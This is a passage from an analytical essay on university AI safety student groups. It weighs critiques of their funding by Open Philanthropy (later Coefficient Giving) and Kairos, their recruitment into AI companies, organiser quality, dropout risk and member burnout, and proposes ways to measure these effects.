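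These figures describe people whom MATS had selected for research on alignment. A club's members are less committed, so a larger share may take ordinary jobs at AI companies, though many of those were computer science students who would have done so anyway. Groups' own reports don't show how often this happens, because they list successes. Khire and colleagues count Georgia Tech members who went into AI safety roles, so a member who left to train larger models would not appear. Kairos's count of about 80 people also leaves out such members, and Kairos has not said how many people it removed because of their employer, or where they worked. Publishing that number would be the easiest way to answer this question.

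### The charge that the movement built the AI companies

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the much broader accusation that people who feared AI helped create the companies now building it. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by an institute concerned about AI risk, and warnings about superintelligence inspired several of OpenAI's founders. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. He adds that the movement built a recruiting pipeline that supplied a substantial share of the leading companies' top researchers, and that its leaders openly supported this from 2015 to 2022.

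Most of these events happened before there were many student AI safety groups, so only the claim about recruitment applies to the groups, and Landau-Taylor gives no numbers for it. Student groups do put their members in contact with AI companies, though. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research attended the 2022 retreats of Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. Much safety research now happens inside AI companies, as Transformer notes, so a group that wants to place members in safety research jobs can hardly avoid those companies.

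One commenter on Bergal's essay thought that field-building had probably done more harm than good overall if it is blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that it must then also get credit for the whole movement of people now worried about AI. They added that so much money and interest now flows into AI for other reasons that new recruits will accelerate it much less than the early ones did. This last reply is the most relevant to a funder in 2026, who can influence only future recruitment. Computer science students today already know about AI companies without a campus club.

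One commenter suggested judging each programme by the jobs it leads to. Some programmes mostly put people in jobs that reward building more powerful systems or gaining personal power, while others put them in jobs that reward helping people understand what is happening. An organiser could use this test when choosing speakers and recommending jobs. The reader who commented on Kairos's post also wanted a robust programme that encourages people to leave jobs in which they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing this.

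### Organisers who do harm

In 2022 Zabel worried that paying organisers better would attract people who did not share the funder's aims. In principle she did not mind what motivated them, and her post with Bergal said, "We're funding work, not feelings." But a funder can't easily tell whether an organiser is doing good work. An organiser who cares little about the funder's aims may leave abruptly for a better offer, or gradually start using the group for something else. Zabel hoped that a larger staff would help Open Philanthropy avoid funding organisers who only pretended to share its goals.

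Bergal was more concerned about ambitious organisers who understood little. Bergal and Zabel admit in their post that Open Philanthropy's standards might prove too strict, but also that they might already be too low. If they were too low, Open Philanthropy had made the most promising people less likely to get involved, made the community less useful to them, and damaged the trust that let its members work together quickly.

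The damage a weak organiser can do depends on what would have happened without a group. Suppose five able students at a leading university would each have a 20 per cent chance of entering AI safety anyway, for a total of one expected career. A good group raises each student's chance to 35 per cent and adds 0.75 expected careers. A bad group puts students off, halving their chances and losing 0.5 expected careers. A funder who can't tell good groups from bad ones does good on average only if more than 40 per cent of the groups are good.

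At a college where the same five students would each have had only a 2 per cent chance of a career in the field, even a terrible group can lose at most 0.1 careers. If a good group still adds 0.75, funding groups there produces a net gain as long as about one in eight is good. This supports stricter standards at famous universities than at places where nobody has heard of AI safety, which was Bergal's policy for remote locations. The calculation excludes damage beyond the campus, such as a scandal that makes the news.

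There is little evidence on how many students these groups have put off, because people who dislike a first meeting don't come back to fill in a survey. A 2023 Washington Post investigation of student AI safety groups shows how it might have happened at Stanford. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start the group there, had written in his founding plan that it would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors" because of the risk to its reputation. He told the newspaper that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. His group also stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk, after an old racist message by its author, Nick Bostrom, came to light.

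Stopping the book giveaway was a sensible precaution. Avoiding sceptical professors may have protected the group's reputation for a while, but it also kept beginners from hearing informed disagreement. Able students who look for the other side of an argument might well have left for that reason.

The main safeguard is the selection of organisers, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Kairos has published a test of how well it works. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had evaluated 31 organisers without making them an offer, and some of them probably ran groups anyway. It could compare those groups, a few years later, with the groups of organisers who had only just passed. If the groups run without an offer did as well, the selection was achieving little.

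### One funder for most groups

The Washington Post reported that wealthy technology philanthropists were recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI. It said that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a talent pipeline that included think tanks, prizes, YouTube channels and scholarships. A new fellowship could pay student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. Over about 18 months, AI safety groups had appeared on some 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students with this funding.

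Open Philanthropy replied that the half billion was roughly everything it had spent on AI in eight years, including its grants for effective altruism and existential risk. Less than 5 per cent had gone to student-oriented work such as groups and courses, which is under $25 million, or about $3 million a year. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for a student taking a year off to organise in an expensive city. A student organising for ten hours a week over a thirty-week academic year would get about $11,500 at that rate, and most grants were much smaller than the maximum. Open Philanthropy gave one American group's annual spending as a typical budget: about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books and other reading, $200 on software and $3,000 on a retreat.

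These corrections matter, because a reader of the article could easily have thought that students on twenty campuses were each receiving $80,000. But they only address how much Open Philanthropy spent on students. The worry about its influence concerns how much of the students' funding it provided, and a $7,500 grant that is trivial to a large foundation may be nearly all the money a club has.

The funder can influence students' views without telling anyone what to think. Students who already agree with it are more likely to apply, and its staff are more likely to be impressed by them. The students it funds then choose the readings and speakers for everyone else. Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, also funds MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, so a student can go from a first meeting to a fellowship to a job entirely within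 organisations it supports. Handing the groups to Kairos put another organisation between them and the funder, but Open Philanthropy had already funded Kairos's work with them. In its 2026 announcement, Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans".

*Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), a participant's account of a workshop run by the MIT and Harvard groups, describes how the workshop takes people who have shown interest in AI safety in their college reading groups and adjusts their focus "by surrounding them with other like-minded people". The writer thinks such groups are pivotal to AI safety and doesn't mean this as a criticism. A sceptic would still ask whether participants changed their minds because of the arguments or because of their new friends.

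Critics in the Post's article thought this money had pushed aside more urgent problems. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and others wanted more attention for harms that AI was already causing, such as biased mortgage decisions. Open Philanthropy answered that those harms also deserve a strong response, and that biased systems and catastrophic ones partly share a cause, the difficulty of getting AI to do what its designers intend. It compared the two to present and future damage from climate change, where concern about one does not distract from the other.

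The comparison works better for public policy than for a student who has one free evening a week and must choose how to spend it. But a group takes a student away from work on bias only if the student would otherwise have been likely to do that work, and the article's main example, Mukobi, was not. He had been concerned with animal welfare before he joined Stanford's effective altruism club. He found the danger from AI hard to believe at first, and became convinced as the technology advanced in 2022.

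Some students also had these priorities before Open Philanthropy began paying organisers. When Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow, helped design a course on preventing human extinction in 2018, he expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some cared more about AI becoming as clever as people and destroying them. These students didn't need a paid organiser to reach this view, but Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in 2016 and effective altruism groups were already active, so they may not have reached it independently.

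Dependence on one funder also leaves groups vulnerable to that funder's decisions. When Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends, the change affected every campus at once. A commenter on Bergal's essay expects much more money soon from donors connected with Anthropic. That would give groups a second source of funding, but the money would come from the wealth of a company that builds the most powerful AI systems. It would probably not reassure people who worry that the groups supply such companies with recruits.

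A small club could become more independent of its funders by asking its university to pay for rooms and food. Universities can also teach the subject. Edwards said in 2023 that a postdoctoral fellow would lead a course on alignment in Stanford's computer science department, taught as "a regular Stanford class". Grant money can reach such courses too, since Open Philanthropy had given Edwards and a colleague more than $1.5 million to set up Stanford's initiative on existential risks. But a university teacher is less likely than a student club to depend on the next grant. Kairos could find out how much groups influence opinion by asking new members to rank the dangers of AI and give the best objection to their ranking, then asking again after the course. If the rankings became more similar while the objections got worse, the groups would be teaching conformity.

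### Leaving university

Some of the faster entry into AI safety that Kairos reports comes from people dropping out of university, which Kairos calls highly risky. A student who drops out and finds a job improves Kairos's results but bears the risk personally. Kairos has not said how many people dropped out, how many found work, or how many went back.

Four of Bergal's nine accounts describe people who interrupted their studies. Adam Kaufman took time off from Harvard to stay on at Redwood Research. Max Nadeau took a semester off for an internship, returned, and had a job offer by the time he graduated. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate, took part in MATS and founded Apollo Research. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, found that she wasn't interested in research, and worked as a web developer before founding a conference.

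All four did well, but Bergal chose people who she thought were doing important work, which excluded anyone for whom leaving had failed. A fair estimate would require finding out where everyone who left was two years later. Still, the accounts show the value of being able to go back. Kaufman and Nadeau had work to go to when they left, and Weinberg learned in one semester that a career in research would not suit her. A student who takes a leave of absence can start just as early as one who drops out, and can return if no job follows. An organiser who hears that a member plans to drop out should first ask whether the university allows leave.

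### Pressure and burnout

If full-time study takes 40 hours a week, an organiser who also spends 15 hours on the group works 55 hours, and an undergraduate without a stipend may need a paid job as well.

The best first-hand accounts of strain come from MATS alumni, who are mostly older than student group members and further into the field. In utilistrutil's survey, one called being an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found living on short grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that joining the field would do any good. A third said the overall experience had been slightly negative and left them feeling they had no place in the community. A fourth praised MATS for calming the "insecurity and maladaptive urgency" common among newcomers.

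These views come from a few of the 72 respondents, and many of the others said that MATS had not harmed their careers. However, the survey reached only people accepted by a selective programme, and fewer than half of them. Students who joined a club and were rejected from everything they applied for may feel worse, but nobody has published a survey of them.

One commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, experience or interests. The commenter asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should give it up. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk, and that a lot of people should drop what they are doing because AI risk is an emergency. Someone who sincerely believes that will find it hard to advise a friend neutrally, and in many groups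 the organisers are also the members' friends.

Most members evidently resist any pressure to work in AI safety. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* says that the group's organisers know of about seven former participants who now work in the field. The group's founder, Josh, had expected more members to be pursuing such careers, given how interested they were. This is disappointing for a funder but somewhat reassuring about pressure, though the few most involved could still be under heavy pressure.

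Students who do stay may find their options unnecessarily narrow. Kairos and Constellation write that the field's incentives push capable junior people through research and policy fellowships into full-time research, even when research doesn't suit them. One MATS alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure the change was for the better. A group can help by inviting speakers who left research or decided against AI safety altogether.

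Kairos has tried to write its decision emails so that they nudge people who would do better elsewhere to consider other careers, without discouraging those who take one rejection too hard. It could easily test whether this works by sending a standard rejection to half of the roughly 5,450 people whom SPAR turns away this round and the more careful one to the other half, then asking everyone six months later what they were doing. If 30 per cent of each half replied, the comparison could reliably detect a rise from 10 to about 14.5 per cent in the share who had taken up a different career that suited them.

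Another commenter proposed that Coefficient Giving insure people it had encouraged to leave a job and start a field-building project. If the project failed and they couldn't find decent work, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $120,000 to $300,000 a person. The commenter expected most people to find a job within months, and a four-month claim would cost $8,000 to $20,000. Nobody appears to have tried this. A version for students could be much cheaper, since a student on leave whose plans fail may need only a few months' rent until the next term begins.
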